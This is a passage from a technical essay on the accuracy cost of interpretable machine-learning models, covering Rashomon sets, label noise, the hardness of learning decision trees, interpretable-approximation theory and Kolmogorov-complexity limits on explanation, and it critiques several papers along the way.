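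Dziugaite and colleagues call this loss of accuracy optimisation error, the difference between the training error of the model the search finds in the time available and the lowest training error in the class. It is separate from approximation error and estimation error, and here it arises even though the best readable model is perfect.

There are other examples. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) describes a proof that learning small decision trees is NP-hard even when the tree is allowed an error of 1%. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists similar results for learners that can obtain the correct label of any input they choose. But these results concern the worst case as problems grow. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) points to efficient software that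 finds provably optimal rule lists and small trees for practical data sets.

### Degrees of interpretability

A yes-or-no judgement of interpretability treats a tree with six leaves and a tree with 60 as equally acceptable if both pass. Bertsimas and colleagues use a score instead. For each permitted level of interpretability loss $\ell$, they look for the most accurate model whose loss is at most $\ell$, and the resulting curve shows how much accuracy is lost at each level. The theory still applies at every level, because each $\ell$ defines its own $H_I$. If the analyst chooses among ten levels after seeing the data, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/10$ keeps the guarantee valid. If the curve uses training error, it can't show any gain in accuracy from requiring interpretability.

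A larger change is to judge the interpretability of individual predictions instead of whole models. Ferry and colleagues study hybrids that send some inputs to a readable model and the rest to a black box. They define a hybrid's transparency as the share of inputs it sends to the readable model. In their toy example, the complex class can colour each of 36 squares black or white, so it contains $2^{36}$ patterns. The hybrid treats the middle 16 squares as four larger blocks, each a single colour, which reduces the count to $2^{20} \times 2^4 = 2^{24}$. The logarithm falls by a third, and so, roughly, does the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. If the true pattern in the middle is made of such blocks, the hybrid loses no accuracy.

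Ferry and colleagues' bound is tightest at an intermediate level of transparency, so a hybrid could in principle be more accurate than the black box alone. They caution that the bound is loose and that only experiments can find the best level for a real task. In their experiments, the hybrids did as well as the black box, and sometimes better.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) applies the idea to trees in which a leaf can pass its inputs to a black box. The analyst can cap the share of inputs passed on or add a penalty $\lambda$ for each one. Suppose a leaf misclassifies 20% of its training examples and the black box misclassifies 5% of them. The leaf then passes its inputs on if $\lambda$ is below 15 percentage points, the reduction in error, and keeps them if $\lambda$ is higher. The penalty is easier to compute with, but it can miss some of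 the best compromises that a cap would find.

Growing an ordinary tree and then choosing which leaves pass on their inputs worked about as well as a special method for growing such trees, which they had expected to need. On average over 15 data sets, the error rates of this method and two more elaborate ones were within 0.6 percentage points of one another, but the gaps were as large as 10.9 points on several small data sets. In a test on bird photographs, one network recognised named features of the bird, and a tree with eight levels then predicted the species from them. The tree matched the accuracy of a second network with 60,000 parameters while answering 57% of cases itself. In those cases, a reader can follow how the tree used the features, but not how the first network recognised them.

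### Judges who disagree or have seen the data

A bank's auditors and its customers may be able to read different models. If a model has to satisfy both groups, $H_I$ is the overlap of the sets of models each group can read, which may be empty. If it isn't, the lowest error in $H_I$ is at least as high as the lowest error in either set.

Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, tailor the model to one user instead. The user attaches a signal to each training example, such as whether a tweet contains a word they associate with hate speech. The learner then minimises training error plus a penalty for how uncertain the predictions remain once the signal is known. The penalty is zero if the signal determines every prediction, and one bit if the predictions are still evenly split between two answers. It can improve accuracy when the user's signal is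 closely related to the truth, and can reduce it otherwise.

This allows for different users, but it rewards agreement with their expectations rather than understanding. A model that repeats a user's mistaken belief about a word gets no penalty, as does one that labels every tweet harmless.

Another approach is to ask people about candidate models during the search, as Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) did in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. Their results suggested that people prefer different kinds of simplicity on different data sets, which is a reason not to use one measure of size for every task. Asking only about models that the search has found is consistent with the rule that $H_I$ must be fixed in advance, as long as people would have given the same answers with a different training sample. A doctor who approves a tree because it fits the patients in the training data breaks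 the rule.

The guarantee can be worthless if $H_I$ depends on the training sample. Suppose a judge always passes only the model that has memorised that sample. $H_I$ then contains one model for every sample, so its VC dimension is 0. That model has no training error, but it can be wrong half the time on new papayas.

Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, found a condition under which the class may depend on the sample. Suppose someone replaces one training example, which changes the class. The class is $\beta$-stable if every model in the old class has a counterpart in the new one whose loss differs by at most $\beta$ on every input. One form of their bound adds to the training error a measure of the class's capacity and the term

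$$(1 + 2\beta m)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this term is 0.012 for a fixed class, 0.037 if $\beta$ is 0.0001, and about 2.5, which is vacuous, if $\beta$ is 0.01. The bound is therefore useful only if one example has a tiny influence on which models pass. Foster and colleagues apply their theory to distillation, in which a learner first fits a complex model and then looks for a simpler one close to it, as when an analyst copies a network into a small tree. Dziugaite and colleagues left open whether the explanations people use to judge models could be made stable in this sense.

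## Finding out whether a simple model is accurate enough on real data

The theory gives the accuracy cost of a readable model only to someone who knows the best error in each class, and nobody knows that for real loan applications or hospital records. An analyst has to measure the cost instead:

1. Choose an interpretable class, such as rule lists with at most five rules, and decide how much accuracy would be worth giving up for it.
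2. Set some data aside for testing.
3. Find the best model in the class, using only the remaining data.
4. Train and tune several strong flexible models on the same data, and pick the best without looking at the test data.
5. Compare the two chosen models on the test data, and report the uncertainty in the difference.

Suppose a simple model and a flexible model classify the same 2,000 test cases. Only the flexible model is right on 110 of them, and only the simple model is right on 80. The simple model therefore gets 30 more cases wrong, which makes it 1.5 percentage points less accurate. The standard error of this difference is about $\sqrt{110+80}/2000$, or 0.7 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 points. A hospital that would accept a loss of three points can use the simple model, but one that would accept only one point needs more test cases to decide.

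### Searching for the best short model

A poor search makes the whole class look inaccurate, which was Rudin's objection to judging decision trees by CART. Newer programs look for the rule list $h$ that minimises

$$\hat R_S(h) + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of rules in } h).$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the training error by more than one percentage point. *An accuracy-interpretability tradeoff?*, a set of slides from the appliedAI Institute, describes one such program, CORELS, which uses branch and bound to search lists built from a set of candidate rules. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.35, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34% of the cases. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, because each case gets its answer from the first rule that fits it. Every list that begins with those two rules therefore scores at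 least $0.34 + 2(0.01) = 0.36$, so the program can discard them all at once.

When the search finishes, no list made from the candidate rules has a better score. Similar programs for decision trees penalise leaves instead of rules and give the same kind of guarantee. The guarantee covers only training error, so the test data are still needed. The main limit is the number of features, about 30 for CORELS.

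### What comparisons on tabular data have found

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that CORELS found in criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. According to the appliedAI Institute, three rules are enough to match or beat the accuracy of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts have used. This is a weaker test of claim C (gaining accuracy means losing interpretability), because COMPAS was an existing product, not the best flexible model that could be trained on those records.

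The slides also describe 2HELPS2B, a short points-based score for seizure risk that was as accurate as the best existing methods. Its AUC in cross-validation was 0.819, which means that a randomly chosen patient who had a seizure scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 82% of the time.

In a broader test, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model (one curve per feature) with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. Tuning them all took 68,500 model runs. The paper concluded that there is no strict tradeoff for tabular data. This is good evidence against the strict form of claim B (more accurate models must be more complex), but an additive model may still be less accurate on another data set. Kruschel and colleagues also judged readability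 by inspecting the models' plots themselves, so the study can't show how well other people would understand the models.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* reports that the policy study mentioned earlier, by Bell and colleagues (2022), also found no direct tradeoff between accuracy and explainability. But that study's interpretable models were no easier to explain, so it offers little support to people who reject the tradeoff in order to recommend simple models.

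In other comparisons, the flexible models are more accurate. The same paper summarises tests by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks, where random forests and similar ensembles were the most accurate. The best interpretable method, an algorithm called Chipper, lost only a limited amount of accuracy.

Linear models do much worse in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular tasks. It gives each method an Elo rating based on how often the method beats the others. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each task, on average.

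| Method | Type | Elo rating | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1446 | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 1414 | 8.3% |
| Linear | Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

The rating difference between LightGBM and the linear model implies that LightGBM would win about 97% of their comparisons. The gaps in error are also large. If the best method had an error of 10% on a task, the linear model's gap of 30.6% would mean an error of about 14.4%, and LightGBM's gap of 8.3% would mean about 10.9%. Each entry combines several tuned versions of its method, so even the linear entry is not a single model that someone could read. A single tuned linear model was rated 882.

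A tabular foundation model is a large pretrained network that takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, tested recent ones. On the smallest data sets with only numeric features, logistic regression had an average AUC of 91.2%, compared with 93.7% for LimiX-2, the leading foundation model. On data sets that also had categorical features, logistic regression fell to 77.5%. On medium-sized mixed data sets, LimiX-2 reached 85.5% and the best older method 83.4%. These are one company's results, but they suggest that foundation models may now be more accurate than a simple model that kept up with boosted trees a few years ago.

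A linear model does not represent readable models well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* points out that most benchmarks concentrate on general-purpose algorithms, though TabArena, as described in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), includes one additive model, the explainable boosting machine. Comparing Kruschel and colleagues' results with the linear model's rating suggests that much of the apparent loss of accuracy from interpretability comes from requiring straight-line relationships. Since this loss varies so much between tasks and model classes, no benchmark can replace a test on the analyst's own data.

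### Rashomon sets

The search for a good simple model can be slow, so it would help to know in advance whether one is likely to exist. Breiman noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class $H$ whose training error is within a margin $\theta$ of the lowest:

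$$\{h \in H : \hat R_S(h) \le \hat R_S(\hat h) + \theta\}.$$

The Rashomon ratio is the number of models in this set divided by the number in $H$. For infinite classes, volumes replace the counts.

Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers in each of four postcodes. Ten defaulted in postcode A, 40 in B, 60 in C and 90 in D. A rule labels each postcode "repay" or "default", so there are 16 possible rules.

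| Postcodes labelled "default" | Training error |
|---|---|
| C and D | 25% |
| D | 30% |
| B, C and D | 30% |
| B and D | 35% |
| Any of the other 12 choices | 45% or more |

With a margin of five points, the Rashomon set contains the first three rules, so the ratio is 3/16, or about 19%. One of the three, "default in D only", is shorter than the best rule. A lender who insisted on naming at most one postcode would lose five points on the training data.

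### When a large set contains a simple model

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, which they later published as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, worked out what follows if a simpler class $H_I$ contains a model whose error on new data is within $\gamma$ of the best in $H$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the lowest training error in $H_I$ satisfies

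$$R(h^*) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H_I| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} \;\le\; \hat R_S(\hat h_I) \;\le\; R(h^*) + \gamma + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 examples, 526 simple models and $\delta = 0.005$, the training error of the best simple model is at most 2.5 points below the best possible error in $H$, and at most $\gamma$ plus 1.6 points above it.

A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that $H_I$ contains such a model. If a fraction $r$ of the models in $H$ are good, and $H_I$ consists of $k$ models drawn at random from $H$, the chance that $H_I$ misses all the good ones is about $(1-r)^k$. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random draw of 526 models has about a 0.5% chance of missing them all. If only 0.1% are good, it takes a draw of 5,156 models to get the same chance.

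Rule lists are not a random draw from a larger class. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that the example is artificial, but suggest that some simple classes may be spread through complex ones in a similar way. "Simpler" in this theorem also means only that the class has fewer members, so a random draw of 526 neural networks would count as simpler even if nobody could interpret any of them.

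Another of their theorems does not need the random draw. It assumes that a model's loss changes smoothly with its predictions, and that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a fixed distance. The larger the set, the more distinct simple models it must then contain. But the best complex model is in the Rashomon set, so the second assumption already guarantees a simple model close to it, and smoothness makes that simple model almost as accurate. The two assumptions therefore ensure that an accurate simple model exists, and the size of the set mainly affects how many there are.

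Semenova and colleagues trained logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 data sets. Whenever the ratio was large, the five methods' training accuracies were within about five points of one another, and the models also did well on new data. The methods sometimes performed alike when the ratio was small too, so similar performance doesn't show that the ratio is large.

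The appliedAI Institute turns this into a rule of thumb, which is to try a more interpretable class of models if standard methods perform about equally well. In Breiman's comparisons, an analyst following the rule would try one on the diabetes data, where the forest barely beat the single tree, but not on the digits, where the forest was far better. The rule is easy to apply and often needs no theory of Rashomon sets, because if logistic regression or a pruned tree performs about as well as a forest, the analyst already has a fairly simple, accurate model.

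The ratio is hard to estimate for large classes. Semenova and colleagues measured it for trees of depth seven, and their "large" ratios were around $10^{-37}$ per cent, or one tree in $10^{39}$. Drawing trees at random would almost never find a good one, so they sampled only trees whose leaves already had the best labels, then corrected the estimate for this. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, which can be labelled in $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, ways. Even if every choice of splits had one good labelling, the ratio would be only about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The tiny ratios therefore mostly reflect how many bad labellings the class contains. Highly correlated features can also make the ratio artificially small, so it is useful mainly for comparing data sets within one class.

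For sparse trees, a program called TreeFARMS avoids the sampling problem by listing the whole Rashomon set. A user can then look through the accurate trees and choose one.

### From noisy labels to simple models

The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says it can seem magical that simple, accurate models exist for so many real data sets. Rudin's reply to Breiman attributes this to noisy outcomes, and an earlier paper, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), sets out the steps behind that explanation. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more between samples, so training error becomes a worse guide to error on new data. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices the overfitting and switches to a simpler class. A larger fraction of the models in that class perform nearly as well as its best one, so an even simpler model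 may be among them.

The first step is easy to calculate. If noise flips each label with probability $\rho$, a model with error $e$ now has error

$$\rho + (1-2\rho)e.$$

The variance of a model's loss on one example is its error rate times one minus its error rate. If noise flips 25% of labels, the error of a model that started at 1% rises to 25.5%, and the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.19. The main term in the bound on the generalisation gap grows with the square root of the variance, so that term more than quadruples. For a model that started with 25% error, the term rises by only about 12%.

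Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four real data sets and used cross-validation to choose the depth of a CART tree. The best depth fell as the noise increased. Across 19 data sets, they found that the Rashomon ratio was larger in simpler classes of trees and linear models.

They prove the last result for full decision trees under two main assumptions. First, there must be enough uninformative features that a tree using only those features is never among the good ones. Second, in every good tree, the cases each leaf classifies correctly must outnumber those it classifies incorrectly by at least a fraction $\theta$ of the whole data set. They consider both assumptions typical in practice, but the second is demanding. If $\theta$ is 5%, each leaf needs at least 5% of the data, so a tree can have at most 20 leaves, which rules out full trees deeper than four levels.

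Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same, because it multiplies every difference in error by $1-2\rho$. In the postcode example, flipping 25% of the labels halves the differences on average. The four best rules then have errors of 37.5%, 40%, 40% and 42.5%, all within five points of the lowest, and the ratio rises from 3/16 to 4/16. Semenova and colleagues saw the same tendency when they added noise to 12 real data sets and counted the good trees.

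The source of the noise determines what this means for the lender. If clerks recorded a quarter of the outcomes wrongly, the rule "default in D only" looks 2.5 points worse than the best rule on the recorded outcomes, but it is five points worse at predicting who actually defaults. If the noise is luck in the borrowers' lives, no cleaner outcomes exist, and the rule really is only 2.5 points worse.

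*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that label noise is a reason to use a simpler model class, even if a complex process produced the data. This is reasonable when data are limited, but with more data a more complex class can be more accurate. In the earlier example with 1,000 postcodes, the simple rule was more accurate with one record per postcode but less accurate with five or more, although the outcomes were just as noisy. Noise increases the amount of data needed to find a complex pattern, but doesn't remove the pattern.

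Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of the support for the link between noise and Rashomon sets comes from experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds. They still reject the premise that black boxes are likely to be more accurate for noisy, high-stakes decisions. Their results are a good reason to try simple models first on such data, but they don't show that a simple model will perform best, and a lender with millions of records has less reason to expect that it will.

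### When the search fails

A small accurate tree can exist and still be too hard to find. The fastest known general method, from 1989, takes about $n^{\log_2 s}$ steps, ignoring constants, when there are $n$ features and some tree with $s$ leaves fits the data. That is 810,000 steps for 30 features and 16 leaves, but $10^{18}$ for 1,000 features and 64 leaves. The tree the method returns may also be far larger than the smallest one that fits.

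*Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can learn small trees in general. This holds even if a small tree labels the data perfectly and the learner may return a larger tree that does only slightly better than guessing. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) show in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that, unless RP = NP, it is also intractable in general to turn an accurate model into a small, highly accurate tree, even if the analyst can query the model on any input and the tree may be larger than necessary by any fixed factor.

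Both results concern worst-case data. In practice, programs such as XGBoost routinely find trees that do better than guessing and combine them into accurate models. The results matter more for interpreting a failed search. If CART finds no accurate small tree, one may still exist. But if a program proves that no tree with up to ten leaves has a training error below 20%, a better search won't help, and the analyst needs different features or a larger class of models.

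For photographs and text, there may be no small class of readable models worth searching. Semenova and colleagues cautioned in 2019 that even trees of depth seven may approximate richer models poorly on images. One alternative is a concept bottleneck, in which a network detects named features and a simple model makes the prediction from them, as in the earlier test on bird photographs. The appliedAI Institute lists a loss of accuracy as the drawback of this approach, and the network remains unreadable.

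## Asking whether a complex model has a short, faithful approximation

An analyst who has an accurate complex model can look for a short approximation of it, such as a small decision tree that gives the same answer on nearly every input. If a tree disagrees with a network on 2% of inputs, its error is at most two percentage points higher than the network's, so it could replace the network as well as explain it. But an accurate simple model is not always a faithful approximation, because two models that are each wrong on 20% of inputs can disagree on as many as 40%.

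### Trees built from simple questions

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, worked out when such approximations exist. Their target is the complex model, treated as a function $c$ that answers yes or no. They also fix a base class of simple yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether an applicant's income is above some amount, and build decision trees that ask one of these questions at each split. For a distribution $P$ of inputs and a permitted rate of disagreement $\varepsilon$, they measure the target's complexity by the depth of the shallowest tree $T$ that agrees with it closely enough:

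$$\mathrm{depth}_c(\varepsilon \mid P) = \min\big\{\mathrm{depth}(T) : \Pr_{x \sim P}[T(x) \neq c(x)] \le \varepsilon\big\}.$$

They define three properties that a target can have, relative to the base class:

- It is approximable if, for every $P$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite tree disagrees with it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The tree may be as deep as necessary.
- It is interpretable if there is a function $f(\varepsilon)$, fixed in advance, such that for every $P$ a tree of depth $f(\varepsilon)$ is enough once $\varepsilon$ is small. How small may depend on $P$.
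- It is uniformly interpretable if depth $f(\varepsilon)$ is enough for every $P$ and every $\varepsilon$.

Bressan and colleagues proved that when the base class has finite VC dimension, there are only three possibilities: the target is not approximable, it is approximable but not interpretable, or it is uniformly interpretable at a constant depth. In the last case, one number bounds the depth for every distribution and every level of accuracy. So if the required depth is guaranteed to grow no faster than some rate as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, whether $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, $1/\varepsilon$ or even $2^{1/\varepsilon}$, then some constant depth is enough.

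### Approximating a disk

A disk of radius 1 can illustrate all three cases. The target answers yes inside the disk and no outside.

If the only questions allowed are whether a point is to the left of some vertical line, the disk is not approximable. The points (0, 0) and (0, 2) are on the same side of every vertical line, so every tree gives them the same answer, although only one is in the disk. When $P$ puts half its weight on each point, every tree is wrong half the time.

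A tree can approximate the disk if its questions can use any half-plane. One method is to label many sample points as inside or outside the disk, then give each new point the label of the nearest sample point. This rule divides the plane into cells with straight boundaries, so a tree of half-plane questions can reproduce it. With enough sample points, a variant of the rule becomes arbitrarily accurate under any distribution.

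Bressan and colleagues expect the required depth to grow without limit as the inputs crowd towards the edge of the disk, and a short calculation confirms this. Spread half the inputs evenly around the circle of radius 1, which counts as inside, and half around a slightly larger circle of radius $1+\alpha$. In each direction from the centre, a tree can get both points right only if one of its lines passes between them. A single line does this over a total angle of at most $2\arccos\frac{1}{1+\alpha}$, or about 16 degrees when $\alpha = 0.01$. To keep the error at 10% or less, the lines must separate the two points in at least 80% of directions. A tree of depth $k$ contains at most $2^k - 1$ lines, which gives these minimum values:

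| Gap between the circles ($\alpha$) | Lines needed | Depth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 178 | 8 |
| 0.000001 | 1,778 | 11 |

No fixed depth works for every gap, so the disk is not uniformly interpretable. By the trichotomy, it is not interpretable either.

This changes if we allow a margin, so that the answer doesn't matter for points between radius 1 and radius 1.1. A regular octagon drawn tightly around the disk is then good enough, because its corners are only 1.08 from the centre. Eight questions, one for each side, give the right answer on every point that matters, whatever the distribution. A tree of depth four can do the same by using three lines through the centre to find which side the point faces, then testing the point against that side. With a margin of 0.01 the polygon needs 23 sides, but that number is also the same for every distribution, so the disk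 with a margin is uniformly interpretable.

### From weak agreement to close agreement

The proof of the trichotomy starts with a modest goal, such as finding a tree that disagrees with the target on at most 40% of inputs. Either there is a depth $d$ such that every distribution has a tree of depth $d$ that meets this goal, or for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth fail.

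If there is always such a distribution, no rate $f$ can hold. Bressan and colleagues rule out any proposed rate by mixing hard distributions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They choose the $n$-th distribution so that every tree of depth at most $f(0.4 \times 2^{-n})$ disagrees with the target on more than 40% of that distribution. Since the $n$-th distribution has weight $2^{-n}$, a tree that disagrees on at most $0.4 \times 2^{-n}$ of the whole mixture disagrees on at most 40% of the $n$-th distribution, and so must be deeper than $f$ allows. This holds for every $n$, so $f$ fails at arbitrarily small levels of disagreement.

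If depth $d$ does always achieve 60% agreement, the proof combines many weak trees into a strong one, which is called boosting. For example, a point is inside a triangle if it is on the correct side of three lines, and no single line comes close to describing the triangle. But suppose we pick a rule at random, choosing each line with probability 1/5 and the fixed answer "outside" with probability 2/5. For a point inside the triangle, all three lines are right, so the chosen rule is right with probability 3/5. For a point outside, the fixed answer and at least one line are right, so the probability is again at least 3/5. A vote that weights each rule by its probability is therefore right everywhere. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result from game theory, guarantees a mixture like this for any finite set of inputs if, for every distribution on that set, some tree of depth $d$ reaches 60%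 agreement.

The mixture may contain an enormous number of trees, but a limited number can replace it because the base class has finite VC dimension. Draw $r$ trees from the mixture and let them vote. The vote is right on every input if the share of correct trees never falls more than five points below its share in the mixture. Uniform convergence normally guarantees that a sample of inputs represents every function in a class at once. Bressan and colleagues swap the roles, so that a sample of trees represents the mixture at every input at once. The swapped system also has finite VC dimension when the base class does, so $r$ does not depend on the number of inputs, whereas a simple sampling argument would need more trees as that number grew.

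One can turn the vote into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf gives the majority answer, and the depth is at most $r \times d$. When this construction is applied to a large sample from $P$, the combined tree makes no mistakes on the sample, so by the usual uniform convergence argument it disagrees with the target on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a larger sample but not a deeper tree.

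VC dimension therefore matters for explanation here because it limits how many trees have to vote. It does not measure how readable the questions are, since a half-space question about 1,000 features has 1,000 weights to read. A low VC dimension also does not guarantee a shallow tree. Questions of the form "is the number exactly $i$?", for $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, have a VC dimension of 1, but a tree that uses them to decide whether a number is positive may have to be deep. If half the inputs are 0 and the rest are spread evenly over 1 to 1,000, the tree needs a depth of 800 to get the error down to 10%.

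### How large the constant can be

The proof is a poor guide to the depth a target needs. Three questions are enough for the triangle, but the proof uses an $r$ on the order of the swapped system's VC dimension, which is 2 for half-planes, divided by $0.05^2$. That suggests a depth of about 800 if we set the unspecified constant in the uniform-convergence bound to 1.

Bressan and colleagues have another bound that holds even if the base class has infinite VC dimension. If trees of depth $d$ always achieve a disagreement of at most $\frac12 - \gamma$, then

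$$\mathrm{depth}_c(\varepsilon \mid P) \le \frac{d}{2\gamma^2}\ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For the triangle, with $d = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this allows a depth of 196 for 1% disagreement and 311 for 0.1%. The paper leaves open whether a constant depth is always enough for base classes of infinite VC dimension, or whether some targets need deeper trees for higher accuracy.

The size of the constant matters most when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images of a fixed size. Every approximable target then belongs to the constant-depth case, because a finite tree can reproduce it exactly. For a 16-by-16 image with eight bits per pixel, a tree that tests every bit can reproduce any classifier at depth 2,048. That tree may have $2^{2048}$ leaves, so "uniformly interpretable" can describe a tree that nobody could write down. Depth also understates a tree's size, as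 the parity tree showed, because it counts only the questions on one path. The trichotomy holds for other measures too, such as the number of logical operations in an equivalent formula, but again with a constant of unknown size.

Even at a constant depth, the tree may have to change with the accuracy required. Bressan and colleagues give an example where the target is "is the number 0?" and the available questions are "is it between 1 and $n$?". Let 0 have probability 1/2, and let 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. A single question with $n = 6$ is wrong on 0.8% of inputs, and one with $n = 9$ on 0.1%, but no single $n$ is accurate enough for every $\varepsilon$. The tree may also have to change with the distribution, so a hospital whose patients change may need a new tree of the same depth.

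The theorem gives no practical way to find the tree. The minimax step only proves that a suitable mixture exists, and finding small trees is intractable in the worst case.

### Exact explanations and the shortest program

Two papers use algorithmic information theory to argue that complex models cannot have short, faithful explanations. Both measure complexity with Kolmogorov complexity, which for a function $f$ is written $K(f)$ and is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes $f$ on every input. The choice of programming language changes this number by at most a constant, because a program written in one language can run in another if we add an interpreter of fixed length.

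$K(f)$ can be far smaller than the file that stores a model. A network with seven billion weights, all set to zero, gives the same output for every input, and a one-line program computes the same function. $K$ is also uncomputable. If a program could calculate it, a slightly longer program could find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be much shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Researchers can show that a model has low complexity by writing a short program for it, but they generally can't prove that no such program exists.

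*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a "complexity gap" theorem, which states that an explanation $g$ with sufficiently lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model $f$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input. This is true by definition, because if they agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same shortest program. The theorem rules out an exact explanation shorter than the model's shortest program, but it gives no useful limit on how often a shorter explanation is wrong.

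Rao nevertheless concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The argument depends on the error growing with the model's complexity, $K(f)$, but the bound Rao uses does not grow with it. That bound is only the smallest distance between a correct output and a different one, which amounts to one wrong answer somewhere for a yes-or-no model and zero for a model that outputs real numbers.

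The bound does little to restrict average error. For example, reversing a simple rule's answer on a million randomly chosen 100-bit inputs produces a very complex function, because describing those exceptions takes about 80 million bits. If all inputs are equally likely, the simple rule still agrees with the new function on all but about one input in $10^{24}$. Rao's conclusion holds only if a regulator insists on the right answer for every possible input. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may make contradictory demands, but an approximate explanation might provide the "sufficient transparency" required in the wording he quotes.

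Another of Rao's theorems does address approximation. According to it, explanations of a random yes-or-no function of $n$ bits are almost certainly wrong on at least a quarter of inputs if they are no longer than roughly $2^n - n$ bits. This is false as stated. An explanation could store the answers for three quarters of the inputs and give the more common of the remaining answers for the rest. This would take only about $0.75 \times 2^n$ bits and be wrong on at most an eighth of inputs. The proof adds up the chances that each short program matches the function well, and this total is small only for explanations of up to about $0.18 \times 2^n$ bits.

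With that correction, the theorem does show that some functions have no short approximation. For a random function of 20 input bits, any explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But a model that takes long inputs and fits on a computer is nothing like a random function, because writing out a random function of 1,000 input bits would take about $10^{301}$ bits.

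Rao also claims a minimum error for explanations of every function whose output changes at a limited rate, and takes this to confirm that explanations must get exponentially longer as the number of features grows. But for a fixed error, the stated bound only requires the length to grow in proportion to the number of features. Even this cannot be true of every such function, because a constant function meets the condition and a few bits can describe it exactly. In the proof, Rao mistakes the most a function could vary within a region for the amount it does vary.

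### How long an exact explanation has to be

The argument in Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, is sounder. It covers systems such as language models, which give output $y$ to input $x$ with some probability $Q(y \mid x)$. A completely faithful explanation $e_x$ is a text from which a fixed program can calculate these probabilities for input $x$ to any precision. If each character takes at most $L$ bits and the explanation has $|e_x|$ characters, then

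$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + L|e_x| + 2\log_2(L|e_x|+1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + \text{constant},$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. The constant doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output.

The inequality follows from a standard way of compressing data. A computer that has the explanation can calculate the probabilities and give likelier outputs shorter codes, so that $y$ takes about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The explanation and the code together make a program that produces $y$, so their total length can't be much less than the length of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

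Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot occur together: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. If the right outputs are hard to compress even given the inputs, and the system gives those outputs high probability, a completely faithful explanation has to contain the information needed to get the outputs from the inputs, so it cannot be short.

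The inequality is weaker than this suggests. A program can always print $y$ directly, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never much more than the length of $y$. For a 3,000-character answer, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation longer than about 3,000 characters, which takes roughly three minutes to read. For a loan decision, the output is a single bit, so the inequality sets no meaningful minimum length for the explanation.

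Treating many questions as one long input gives a stronger bound for a global explanation. For example, suppose a model has memorised the birth dates of a million people, spread evenly over a century with no pattern. Each date carries about 15 bits, so an exact explanation of the model needs about 15 million bits. Reading it would take about 33 hours at the speed Suzuki and Wang use, 238 words a minute. Many readers would be satisfied with "it looks up the date in a memorised list", which explains how the model answers but leaves out the list.

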